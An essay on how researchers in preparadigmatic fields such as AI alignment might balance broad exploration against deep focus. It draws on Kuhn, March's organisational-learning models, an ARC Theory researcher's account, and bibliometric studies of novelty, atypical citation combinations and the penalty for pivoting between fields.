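# Should researchers in a preparadigmatic safety field explore broadly or dig deep?

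## Exploration, focus and fields without a shared method

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Its practitioners often call it preparadigmatic, meaning that they do not share a body of exemplary results, methods and standards like those chemists and physicists learn from textbooks. Researchers in every science have to decide how long to stay with one line of work and when to try another. The decision is harder without shared standards, because researchers may have no agreed way to tell whether a year of work went well.

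In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, the mathematician Matolcsi described fifteen months of this at ARC Theory, a group trying to build formal explanations of everything a neural network does. Matolcsi doubted the group's research agenda from the beginning but had a reason to stay, since either the others would make a convincing case for it or Matolcsi would show that it could not work and so free several able people for something else. After half a year, they were repeating the same arguments. Matolcsi stayed for most of another year, largely out of fear that AI safety had no better job for a mathematician who coded badly. That fear turned out to be wrong, as two government AI bodies later made Matolcsi offers.

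Those months did not settle whether the agenda was sound. In one published experiment, a method that drew on the group's ideas did worse than the baseline. Matolcsi considered this a negative result, but an early and inconclusive one. Someone who had debated the objections with Matolcsi replied that they concerned points several layers deep in the argument, and that only a close look at the details could show whether they were fatal. Matolcsi could not tell whether the group's answers were sound but too hard to follow, or whether its members argued well and had deceived themselves. Matolcsi wrote this account after leaving, and the people who stayed judged the agenda's chances differently.

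### Kuhn's stages

The relevant sense of "paradigm" comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), in which the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described mature sciences as passing through long periods of settled work, then crisis, then revolution. The book's second chapter, *The Route to Normal Science*, covers what comes before the first period of settled work. In that chapter, a paradigm is primarily a concrete achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks* or Franklin's work on electricity. It must be novel enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve.

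Before Newton, no single view of light was generally accepted. Some people thought light was particles given off by material bodies. Others thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, or an interaction of the medium with something the eye sent out. Each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, chose which observations to stress, and responded to rival schools as much as to observations of nature. Without a theory to rank them, all facts seemed about equally relevant, so people collected whichever were easiest to find. Kuhn insisted that these people were scientists and that Newton drew on their discoveries, but he judged the net result to be "something less than science".

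Normal science begins when most of a field accepts one achievement as its foundation. Researchers then stop arguing about first principles and take up narrow, exact problems, often with equipment they would never have built without confidence in the framework. Kuhn thought the first paradigm usually emerges when one of the early schools wins over the field, though how paradigms form is still disputed.

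When enough anomalies, or problems that resist solution, accumulate, researchers begin to doubt the framework itself. This crisis ends in revolution if the field moves to a new paradigm. Researchers have no test to determine in advance whether a stubborn problem is a puzzle for the current framework or evidence against it. Priestley believed that the phlogiston theory of combustion had solved a problem that Lavoisier saw as a counterexample. Kuhn wrote in *Revolutions as Changes of World View* that scientists have to learn to see familiar situations afresh after a revolution, and that schools with different paradigms always talk slightly past one another.

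In a 1959 lecture to a conference on scientific talent, Kuhn described an "essential tension" between tradition and innovation. Psychologists there were praising divergent thinking, the freedom to go off in different directions. Kuhn answered that science depends just as much on convergent thinking, and that a good scientist has to be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast. This is because patient work inside a tradition exposes the places where it fails, and a person without firm expectations has nothing for an anomaly to contradict. Andersen (2024), in *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science*, points out that Kuhn assumed individuals working within isolated disciplines. Kuhn also assumed that there was a tradition to master. A newcomer to a preparadigmatic field has to borrow one from a neighbouring science or help to make one, so Kuhn's defence of convergence does not apply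 unchanged to alignment.

### March's distinction

The usual terms for this choice, exploration and exploitation, come from the study of organisations. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) used exploration to mean search, experiment and risk-taking, and exploitation to mean refining and carrying out what an organisation already does. In research, exploration is work on topics, methods or ideas that are new to the researcher or the field, with uncertain returns. Exploitation, a neutral term here, is work that develops a line of research the researcher already knows. It is also called focus or digging deep.

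March thought that an organisation that only explores puts effort into experiments but gains little from them, because it has many undeveloped ideas and no particular competence, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a merely adequate method. He believed organisations tend towards exploitation because its returns come sooner, are more certain and fall closer to the people who did the work. Success at a familiar activity also builds skill, which makes further success more likely and makes unfamiliar alternatives look worse by comparison. A group can become so good at an inferior method that it never gives a better one a fair trial. March called this process potentially self-destructive in the long run.

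The mechanism needs some modification for a field with poor feedback. Matolcsi stayed at ARC because mathematics was the skill Matolcsi had and the few other places that wanted it looked even less promising, rather than because of a run of successes.

March also built a simulation in which reality consists of 30 facts, each with two possible values. The 50 members of an organisation hold beliefs about these facts, and the organisation has an official code of beliefs, which starts blank. In every round, members adopt some of the code's beliefs, and the code shifts towards the majority view among members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code's. On average over 80 runs, the organisation ended up knowing more when its members adopted the code's beliefs slowly. Slow learners kept their differing beliefs long enough for the correct ones to enter the code. For any given average learning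 speed, a mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group.

Before beliefs settled, slow learners contributed most of the improvement but fast learners got most of the benefit, so nobody had an obvious private reason to learn slowly. Newcomers had a similar effect to slow learners. When March let the facts change over time and kept the membership fixed, the code's accuracy eventually fell to chance. When each member had a one-in-ten chance of being replaced each round, accuracy stayed at a moderate level, even though the recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced.

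A later paper, *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, concludes from this that a well-organised group can learn where isolated individuals cannot. But March's result comes from a simulation, which assumes that the code can shift towards the members who are closer to the truth. A preparadigmatic field has no reliable way of identifying those people, so diversity alone may not help it as it helped March's organisation.

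A second model in the paper concerns competition. Against a single rival, an organisation with a higher average performance has the advantage, however variable its results. As the number of rivals grows, coming first depends increasingly on variability, and in the limit the average stops mattering. Someone who wants one outstanding success in a crowded field therefore has a reason to gamble that doesn't apply to someone who wants to avoid coming last.

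### One project, one career, the whole field

March remarked that the same trade-off recurs for individuals, organisations and the wider social system. In research, it helps to separate three choices: which ideas and methods to put into one project, how far each project in a career departs from the ones before, and how many people in a field work on each line of research at a given time.

Answers at these levels can differ, because a field can be broad while each of its members is narrow. Kuhn's early electricians are an example. One group treated attraction and the generation of charge by friction as fundamental, and put off studying conduction for as long as it could. Another began from conduction and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Together they covered far more of the subject than either did alone. A field can also be narrow while its members are broad. If all twelve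 researchers in a field switch each year to that year's most discussed topic, each will have worked on ten topics after a decade, but the field will have studied only one at a time.

Evidence about one level is therefore weak evidence about another. If papers that combine distant ideas do well, that does not mean researchers should keep changing topics, since a person can spend a whole career on one unusual combination. Interests can also differ between levels. Matolcsi originally stayed largely to help others, by freeing colleagues from a failing agenda, and Matolcsi bore the burden. If every sceptic leaves an agenda early, only people who already believe in it will remain to judge it.

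### Why researchers call alignment preparadigmatic

Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents and goals are), explains in *Pre-paradigmatic* that the term means a field lacks generally accepted concepts, theories and methods. The group adds that people in the area broadly agree on which cluster of problems they want a paradigm for.

Across alignment as a whole, even that much agreement is doubtful. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three aims that are all called alignment: getting systems to do the tasks their developers intend, keeping deployed systems from worsening harmful social trends, and preventing very capable future systems from taking control. These aims can conflict. A language model that invents fewer facts is more reliable and spreads less misinformation, but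 a researcher worried about takeover may object that it is also more capable, without any added safeguard to match.

Alignment research also has few shared standards of evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external adversarial test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. With ten papers and a single coder, the estimate is rough, and the true share with independent checks could be as high as about 28%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that at any moment most alignment research could be right or most of it wrong, and researchers might be unable to tell which. It also warns against relying on trial and error, since an over-optimistic judgement of safety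 could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone caught the mistake.

Not everyone agrees that every part of the field is preparadigmatic. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Lee Sharkey, who works on it, argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that it took its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and earlier work on neural networks. For instance, researchers look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron, much as neuroscientists did with living neurons in the 1950s. In his view, the subfield has a paradigm that is now in crisis, with anomalies that include the lack of a satisfactory definition of a "feature", its basic unit. Sharkey grants that someone who regards interpretability as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it preparadigmatic.

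Researchers in a field in crisis can work from a list of known failures, while researchers in competing preparadigm schools may not agree on what counts as a failure. Alignment probably contains both situations, so advice that suits one part of the field may not suit another.

### Measures of success and four positions

Most of the evidence on exploring and focusing comes from established sciences, where analysts can follow citations across millions of papers. Much of it concerns hit papers, which are the most cited in their field and year (usually the top 5%). Hit status measures attention, which a paper can attract by extending a familiar line of work.

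Disruption is an attempt to measure something else: whether later papers cite a work without citing the sources it built on. Funk and Owen-Smith devised the index for patents, and Wu, Wang and Evans then applied it to scientific papers, according to the short history in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026). The formula, as given in *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), is

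D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

where A is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and C the number that cite only the references. If those numbers are 60, 20 and 20, the score is 0.4. Scores run from −1, for work that later authors always cite along with its sources, to +1, for work that has displaced them, although *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) disputes that a high score marks a breakthrough.

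There are four competing views on how researchers should proceed. The first is that they should take on risky projects and combine ideas that are rarely combined, because such work produces a disproportionate share of exceptional results. The second is that people do best close to what they already know. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a penalty even for doctoral applicants who change discipline, and finds that those who enrol are no more likely to produce exceptional work. The third view, between these two, is that researchers should explore several topics first and then concentrate on one. The fourth is that the choice should be made at the level of the field, which should spread its members over many lines of work so that each of them can stay with one.

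## The case for risky projects and unusual combinations

The case for risky research starts from the fact that little published work is risky. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) studied biomedical chemistry using about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, the database of the US National Library of Medicine. The library tags abstracts with the chemicals they concern. Foster and colleagues built a network of these chemicals, linking two whenever the same article was tagged with both. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and almost 85 million links. They then used an algorithm to divide it into clusters of chemicals that tend to appear together. These clusters roughly match subfields.

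Every link in a new article counted as one of five strategies:

- A **jump** involves a chemical that is new to the network.
- A **new consolidation** links two known chemicals in the same cluster for the first time.
- A **new bridge** links two known chemicals in different clusters for the first time.
- A **repeat consolidation** reports a known link within a cluster.
- A **repeat bridge** reports a known link between clusters.

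For example, a 2007 article showed that a short protein fragment defends neurons against kainic acid, a toxin. Both substances already belonged to a neurobiology cluster, but nobody had linked them, so this was a new consolidation.

Between 1983 and 2008, repeats made up 85.8% of all links, first-time links between known chemicals 12.4%, and jumps 1.8%. These shares hardly changed over the period, although the number of untried links for every known one rose from 22 to 188. Most untried links may be physically impossible or pointless, but Foster and colleagues still thought that scientists were missing opportunities. In a simple model of choice that they fitted to the yearly counts, the preference for repeating known links over trying new ones rose sharply over the period.

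The 85.8% is a share of links, so it doesn't mean that six in seven papers contained nothing new. An abstract that names six chemicals contributes 15 links, of which only one may be new. The figure also leaves out projects that failed and never reached a journal, so scientists may attempt risky work more often than they publish it.

### Whether risk pays on average

Papers received 2.26 more citations on average when their strategy was ten times less probable. Jumps and new consolidations did well, so the advantage did not depend on joining distant subfields. Papers with rare strategies were also more likely both to be ignored and to have a large impact. A strategy's rarity accounted for 29% of the variation among 100 citation averages, one for each strategy in each of 20 years. It would predict a single paper's citations much less accurately.

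To find out whether a scientist who wanted only citations should take the risk, Foster and colleagues sorted whole articles into three types. A repeat project contains no new links or chemicals, a new project contains at least one new link but no new chemical, and a jump project contains at least one new chemical. Over 1983–2002, published repeat projects averaged 8.38 citations, new projects 11.00 and jump projects 12.90. The expected return from starting a project is its chance of success multiplied by the average citations if it succeeds. A new project therefore breaks even with a repeat project when

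p(new) × 11.00 = p(repeat) × 8.38

which gives p(new) = 0.76 × p(repeat). The same calculation for jumps gives 8.38 / 12.90, or 0.65. If 80 out of 100 repeat projects lead to a publication, then at least 61 out of 100 new projects and 52 out of 100 jump projects have to do so for the risk to be worthwhile.

Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that risky projects succeed this often, and concluded that repeating is probably the best strategy for maximising citations. They could not observe the success rates, so this was a judgement. It seems reasonable for biomedical chemistry, but someone who thinks that new projects succeed 80% as often as repeats could accept every number in the calculation and reach the opposite conclusion. The calculation also values a failed project at zero. That may be right for the scientist's citation count, but a field benefits from learning that an approach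 does not work, especially if other people were about to try it.

The journal version appeared in 2015. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) reports the same main results as the preprint. Repeated links outnumbered new ones by about six to one, innovative papers had a higher average and wider spread of citations, and the rewards for innovation were too small to balance the risk. The release does not give the break-even thresholds, so the 76% and 65% figures come from the preprint. The release also describes a companion model of how a whole field can search efficiently, in which experiments should become riskier as the field matures.

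Foster and colleagues suggested that even if risk isn't rewarded on average, some scientists take it for a chance at extraordinary success. They collected 241,176 articles that 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry published in the 30 years before each prize. These articles contained more jumps and more new consolidations than the literature as a whole. The most highly cited articles showed a similar pattern. The increases were small in absolute terms but substantial relative to how rare these strategies are.

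This fits March's model of competition, since prizes go to people at the extreme of the distribution and a strategy with a worse average can still be the best way to win one. But the sample starts with winners, so it leaves out people who took as many risks and won nothing. Foster and colleagues also left open whether high achievers take more risks, see further ahead or are just luckier.

### A familiar base with a few unusual sources

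Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, used reference lists instead of chemical links, which are specific to one area of science, so they could compare 17.9 million papers across all fields. They recorded which pairs of journals each paper cited together, then compared how often each pair appeared with how often it would appear by chance.

To estimate chance, they repeatedly shuffled the citations between papers, while keeping the number of citations that each paper gave and received. Each pair of journals then gets a z-score:

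z = (observed count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

The score is positive when authors cite the two journals together more often than chance would predict, and negative when they do so less often. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

A paper has one score for each pair of sources in its reference list. Uzzi et al. summarised these scores with two numbers. The median score measures conventionality, or how commonly the paper's sources are cited together. The 10th-percentile score measures "tail novelty", or how atypical the paper's most unusual pairings are. Uzzi et al. called a paper highly conventional if its median score was in the upper half across all papers, and high in tail novelty if its 10th-percentile score was below zero.

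Suppose a paper on tangled DNA cites five articles, four from different biology journals and one from a journal of knot theory. Five sources make ten pairs, and their scores might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Pairs | z-scores |
|---|---|
| Six pairs of biology journals | 110, 130, 150, 160, 180, 200 |
| Four pairs that include the knot theory journal | −8, −5, −3, 4 |

The median is 120. Half of all papers in the 1990s had a median above 99.5, so this paper is highly conventional. Its lowest tenth is below zero, so it is also high in tail novelty. It would lose that novelty but stay conventional if a fifth biology article replaced the one on knot theory. If all five sources came from unrelated disciplines, the paper would be novel but have no conventional base.

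In longer lists, unusual sources can make up a smaller share. Forty sources from 40 journals form 780 pairs, and three outside sources would appear in 114 of them, or about 15%. If all those pairs were atypical, the 10th percentile would fall below zero.

Uzzi et al. then counted hit papers (the top 5%), using citations over eight years. For papers from 1990 to 2000, the number of hits per 100 papers was:

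| | High tail novelty | Low tail novelty |
|---|---|---|
| High conventionality | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Low conventionality | 5.33 | 2.05 |

Papers high in both conventionality and tail novelty became hits at nearly twice the base rate of 5 in 100. Papers between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality did best, so the successful papers consisted overwhelmingly of familiar combinations. Teams of three or more produced high tail novelty in 49.7% of their papers, compared with 36.1% for single authors, and their papers were no less conventional.

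Later work has reproduced the main pattern. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024) found it in OpenAlex, a different publication database. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) found it in successive decades, although the hit rate of papers that combine novelty with convention has fallen since the 1960s.

Most hits came from papers that were not high on both measures. Only 6.7% of papers were high on both, and they produced about one hit in eight. Even among those papers, only 9.11% became hits.

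It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the ideas themselves. A paper with a conventional base usually belongs to an active area with many people who might cite it, and Uzzi et al. accept that being in the mainstream may explain part of the pattern. Authors also choose references partly to present their work to readers. Uzzi et al. give the example of Newton, who presented the laws of gravitation in accepted geometry rather than his new calculus, which had been important to his insights. Adding familiar references for reviewers makes a paper look more conventional, even though the research is the same.

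In alignment, the conventional base is harder to supply than the unusual combinations, because the measure assumes a large literature in which authors already agree on which sources belong together.

### Higher variance and later recognition

A pairing can be atypical even if hundreds of papers have made it before. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) used a stricter standard and counted only pairs of journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together. It gave more weight to pairs that were harder to make, based on each journal's citation profile, meaning the other journals cited alongside it. Each new pair added 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two profiles to the paper's score, so a pair with similar profiles added little and a pair with no overlap added a full point.

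Wang and colleagues applied this to 661,643 papers published in 2001 and tracked their citations for 15 years. About 89% of the papers contained no new pairs. The team called the top 1% in each field highly novel.

One of these papers reported how valproic acid works. Doctors had long used the drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder and knew that it could cause birth defects, but nobody knew what it acted on directly. Peter Klein and colleagues connected research on the drug with separate research on histone deacetylase, an enzyme that reduces the activity of genes. They proposed that the drug blocks the enzyme, then compared the drug with a known blocker and with other chemicals to rule out alternative explanations. The paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 possible pairs, and nine of those pairs were new. The paper became one of the most cited in its field and prompted many studies of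 valproic acid as a cancer drug.

Most highly novel papers did not do so well. Wang and colleagues compared highly novel papers with papers that made no new pairs, adjusting for field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration. The dispersion of citations was 18% higher for the highly novel papers. Their odds of being in the top 10% rather than the middle 80% were 18% higher, and their odds of being in the bottom 10% were 15% higher.

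The advantage was larger for reaching the most cited 1% of papers, with 57% higher odds. If a comparable ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching that group, this raises the chance to about 1.6%. That could matter a great deal to a funder with thousands of projects, but one researcher with a few dozen papers might never notice it.

Recognition also came late. In the first two years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the top 1% most cited. They had a significant advantage only from the fourth year, which then grew. Moderately novel papers, which made new pairs but fell short of their field's top 1% for novelty, took at least nine years to gain an advantage. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors (average citations per recent article) about 17% lower than those of comparable papers. Publication in a leading journal did not remove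 the delay.

Much of the eventual success came from other fields. Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the papers most cited in other fields, but no significant advantage in their own. Wang and colleagues saw this as consistent with resistance from established paradigms. Another possible explanation is that the new connection was more useful to researchers in other fields.

The delay affects the break-even calculation because Foster and colleagues counted citations for only three years after publication. The innovative papers were already ahead by then, but a longer count might well increase their lead and so lower the success rate that risky projects need to break even. The two studies define novelty differently, so the 15-year results can't be applied directly to the chemical data. A researcher whose contract ends after three years would also have little use for later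 citations.

Researchers disagree about where the risk falls. *The Right Job and the Job Right* also reports that highly novel papers have about 50% higher odds of becoming big hits, but finds that novelty reduces uncertainty about a published paper's citations. In this analysis, novel papers tend to appear in top journals, and the main risk is failing to get published. If that is correct, data on published papers miss most of the risk, and the success rates that Foster and colleagues had to guess matter even more.

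Part of the disagreement may come from how studies measure novelty. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) notes that peer review is the only method generally accepted across disciplines. Wang and colleagues' main measure counts a new pair only if another paper reuses it within three years, so it partly builds later success into the definition of novelty. Their results were consistent when they relaxed this condition.

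Some evidence suggests that these measures capture what scientists mean by risk. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, describe a survey that asked authors whether a paper they had published in 2009 was in a high-risk, high-reward area. Papers that authors said were in such areas had more citations on average, and their citation counts varied more. The authors' answers also correlated with Uzzi et al.'s measure of atypicality.

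### Surprising work by outsiders

A paper's reference list shows where its sources come from but little about its subject. Shi and Evans (2023) measured subject and sources separately in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, using keywords to represent a paper's contents and the journals it cites to represent its contexts. Their data covered 19.9 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents.

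They trained a model on the combinations that appeared up to a given year and used it to predict the next year's. A paper is surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. The model assumes that people combine things that are already close together and popular. This assumption works well for most research. In biomedicine, the model ranked a published combination of keywords above a random one about 98% of the time.

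Shi and Evans found that the least predictable papers did best. They counted the top 10% of each year's papers as hits, a looser standard than Uzzi et al.'s. Biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as random papers to be hits, and those with the most surprising sources were four times as likely. Papers with both were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits.

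How surprising a paper's contents (its keywords) were was almost uncorrelated with how surprising its contexts (its sources) were. For example, an article that introduced a tool for searching protein and DNA databases was in the 97th percentile for the surprise of its sources but only the 15th for its keywords. It brought computing into biology rather than reporting a surprising biological discovery, and it became one of the 15 most cited papers ever.

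Prizes followed a different pattern from citations. Nobel-winning papers had unusual keywords but *less* surprising sources than average. Foster and colleagues similarly found that prizewinners made more new links within clusters. Shi and Evans suggest that disciplines reward surprises their own members can appreciate and undervalue work that crosses their boundaries. Alternatively, deep work within one discipline may produce some discoveries that are cited less than they deserve. Either way, the case for combining distant fields is stronger if the aim is citations than if it is the kind of discovery that wins a Nobel Prize.

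Shi and Evans also asked who produces surprising work. They compared careers in which one person had published in an unusual combination of fields, teams whose members came from an unusual combination of backgrounds, and what they called expeditions, in which authors publish in a journal far from their usual ones. The chance of a hit rose gradually with the variety of careers and teams, but faster with the distance of the expedition. Papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits, and expeditions did well even when neither the team nor its members had varied backgrounds.

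A specialist can therefore produce surprising work by bringing a familiar method to people who have never used it. The result held in physics and biomedicine but not for patents, where inventors routinely search widely and crossing between fields is too common to stand out.

Shi and Evans do not claim that expeditions cause success. Their data include only expeditions that ended in a publication, and an outsider may need an exceptionally good result to get into a distant field's journal. If most expeditions end in rejection, a researcher who starts one is much less likely to succeed than the published papers suggest.

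*The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) cites a 2019 study as evidence that established researchers keep out some good work by outsiders. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Zivin looked at subfields after the death of a star scientist. Outsiders then published more freely there, and their articles brought new and highly cited approaches to established problems. This suggests that fields can exclude useful ideas, but it does not show that a typical outsider has one.

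### Taking risks without changing topic

Together, these studies support adding a few unfamiliar elements to otherwise well-grounded work much more strongly than they support changing topics frequently. Foster et al., Uzzi et al. and Wang et al. measured individual papers rather than careers. Shi and Evans did measure careers, and found that varied ones were less strongly connected with success than single expeditions were.

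An expedition still takes researchers away from their usual readers, and there is separate evidence that papers far from their authors' earlier work are cited less on average. But a researcher who applies an old skill to a new problem gives up less than one who also has to learn a new skill. Franzoni and Stephan quote an eminent scientist who changed research agenda at 55 and worried about leaving a field as one of its leaders, and about how hard it would be to get funding and persuade people to collaborate, but never about finding nothing. Those worries came from changing fields, and a risky project within the same field would have avoided most of them.

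Staying with one topic can also be the riskier choice. Franzoni and Stephan describe James Allison, who spent most of his career on CTLA-4, a molecule that restrains the immune system's T cells. In the mid-1990s he realised that blocking it might help the body to attack cancer. But cancer vaccines had shown very little effect, and several antibodies meant to stimulate the immune system had caused serious harm. Clinicians became sceptical of the whole approach and drug companies lost interest. Allison persisted with a small biotechnology company, whose drug won US approval in 2011, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. His career looks cautious if risk is measured by changes in topic, but he was betting on an approach that most of the field had given up on.

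The valproic acid paper was risky in a different way, but it also depended on existing knowledge. Klein and colleagues could make their nine new pairs useful because they knew the existing research on the drug and the enzyme, and which experiments could test a connection between them. Someone who moved to a new topic every year would probably make unusual pairs easily, but would have more trouble recognising which were worth testing.

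## The case for staying within one's expertise

Klein and colleagues could test a link between a drug and an enzyme because they already knew the research on both. Jones (2009) argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that if knowledge accumulates, each generation of innovators has to learn more of this background before it can add anything. People can study for longer or learn a narrower area, but Jones argued that either response leaves each of them able to do less alone. They then depend more on teams, and economic growth may suffer.

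Specialists have an advantage because they have already done the work of reaching the frontier of one field. Someone who changes field has to do that work again, and it takes more effort as fields get deeper.

Although alignment is a young field, its researchers rely heavily on machine learning, mathematics and other mature subjects, and a newcomer who doesn't know the relevant one may have years of it to learn. The burden should otherwise be lighter than in an older field, because alignment doesn't have a long series of settled results to master. *Innovation by Displacement* suggests that the burden also lifts during scientific revolutions, so that newcomers reach the frontier sooner, as they did in quantum physics in the 1920s.

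### Measuring how far a paper departs from earlier work

Jones also helped run a very large test of whether specialists do better. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured how far papers departed from their authors' earlier work and compared this distance with the papers' success. *Nature* published the study in 2025.

The team looked at which journals a paper cites and which journals its author's papers had cited over the previous three years. They turned each set of references into a vector, which here is a list of counts with one number for each journal. The pivot size is

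pivot size = 1 − (new · past) / (‖new‖ × ‖past‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The top is the sum, across all journals, of the new count times the past count. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, and a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts.

Suppose an author's recent papers cited journal A 30 times and journal B 10 times, and a new paper cites each of them 10 times. The top of the fraction is (10 × 30) + (10 × 10) = 400. The lengths are 14.1 and 31.6, and their product is about 447. The similarity is therefore 0.89 and the pivot size 0.11. Other reference lists would give the following scores:

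| References in the new paper | Pivot size |
|---|---|
| 15 to A, 5 to B | 0 |
| 10 to A, 10 to B | 0.11 |
| 20 to B only | 0.68 |
| 20 to other journals only | 1 |

The first paper scores zero because it cites the two journals in the same proportions as before. For papers with several authors, Hill and colleagues averaged the authors' scores.

High scores are common, with a median of 0.60 among 2020 papers unrelated to COVID-19. A single paper's reference list is fairly short, so it will rarely match three years of citations closely, even if the author hasn't changed subject. Journals are also only a rough guide to topics. An alignment researcher could switch research agendas, keep citing the same few machine learning conferences, and get a low score.

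### The pivot penalty

The published version of the study covers 25.8 million papers in 154 fields from 1970 to 2015. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits (again the top 5%), compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The hit rate fell steadily as pivots grew, a pattern the team called the pivot penalty.

Some of the gap could arise because weaker researchers pivot more, so Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person. A researcher's smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than their other work, and their largest were 1.8 points less likely. This gap of 3.9 points is smaller than the 5.2 points in the raw data, so differences between researchers seem to explain only about a quarter of the raw gap.

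The penalty appeared in 93% of the fields and grew over time in 88% of them, as the burden of knowledge would predict. It also appeared in patents, where the hit rate was 8.0% for the smallest pivots and 3.8% for the largest. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* examines a case that suggests the opposite, the deep learning revolution, in which a field's methods changed quickly.

Other measures of success gave similar results. Papers with the largest pivots were 43% less likely to be cited in a patent than those with the smallest. Among patents granted to companies, those with the largest pivots were worth 29% less, judging by how share prices responded. Preprints with large pivots were also less likely to be published. The preprint data help with a problem in the studies of risky research, which could not observe projects that never reached a journal. If large pivots are published less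 often, the published record probably understates the penalty.

Someone who wants one outstanding success might accept a lower average in return for more variable results, as in March's model of competition. Hill and colleagues looked for this trade-off and did not find it. Papers from large pivots received fewer citations across the whole distribution, and they were even scarcer among the top 1% and top 0.1% of papers than among the top 5%.

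Wang and colleagues found a different pattern for highly novel papers, which were more likely than ordinary papers to reach the top 1%. They measured whether a paper combined sources in a way that was new to science, which an author can do with sources they know well. Hill and colleagues measured whether a topic was new to the author, even if thousands of other people had worked on it. Novelty to science seems to offer a chance of exceptional success in return for the risk, but Hill and colleagues found no such benefit when the topic was new to the author.

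### What large pivots lack

Hill and colleagues also used Uzzi et al.'s method to score each paper's combinations of sources. Papers with large pivots had more atypical combinations than other papers but were much less conventional, lacking the grounding in familiar sources that most successful papers have.

Weak grounding is probably only part of the explanation. In Uzzi et al.'s data, papers with high novelty and low conventionality were hits 5.33% of the time, close to the base rate and well above the 2.2% for the largest pivots. The two studies defined their categories differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who move far from their earlier work lack something besides grounding.

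Reputation may explain the penalty for pivoting to a new area, since readers may pay more attention to people they know, and a researcher who moves leaves those readers behind. When Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person published in the same journal at around the same time, the penalty was about 28% less steep. Reputation or audience may therefore account for some of the penalty, but most of it remained. It was only slightly weaker for people early in their careers, who have less of a reputation to lose. Investors and inventors, who probably care less about an author's standing in a discipline, also valued large pivots less.

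These findings seem to conflict with Shi and Evans's result that expeditions into distant journals do unusually well. Part of the explanation may be that Shi and Evans looked at where researchers published, while Hill and colleagues looked at what researchers cited. A physicist who publishes in a biology journal but cites mostly familiar physics would count as making a long expedition in the first study but only a small pivot in the second. Both results can be true if successful outsiders tend to bring their own expertise.

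Dashun Wang, who led the pivot study with Jones, gives advice that fits this reading. In Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields*, he suggests that researchers who switch fields should anchor their new work in the conventions of either their old field or their new one.

### Two shocks from outside

Even comparing papers by the same person can mislead, because people may pivot at bad moments. Someone whose project has failed or whose funding has run out may move to a new topic and also do worse for a while, without the move causing the decline. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that pushed or pulled people into new work.

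The first kind of event was a retraction, in which a journal withdraws a paper, often because its results are unreliable. The team found about 13,500 retractions between 1975 and 2019. They identified researchers who had cited one of these papers before it was retracted but had not written it. They compared these researchers with others who had published at a similar rate and had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

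They followed both groups for four years before and four years after the retraction and used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. For example, if the hit rate fell by 1.0 point among affected researchers and 0.6 points among the others, the estimate would be a fall of 0.4 points. This removes stable differences between the groups and any trend they share. It relies on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the retraction.

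| Researchers affected | Change in pivot size | Change in hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cited the retracted paper at least once | +0.025 | −0.4 percentage points |
| Cited it several times | +0.037 | −0.7 percentage points |

Both changes began around the year of the retraction and were larger for people who had relied more heavily on the paper. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller study of psychologists. After a project tried to replicate 100 psychology papers and failed with 64, people who had cited those 64 pivoted more and had less impact.

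This is good evidence that losing a foundation causes researchers both to move and to have fewer hits, but weaker evidence that the move causes the loss of hits. A retraction can also harm researchers in other ways, such as by casting doubt on their earlier papers or making months of unfinished work useless.

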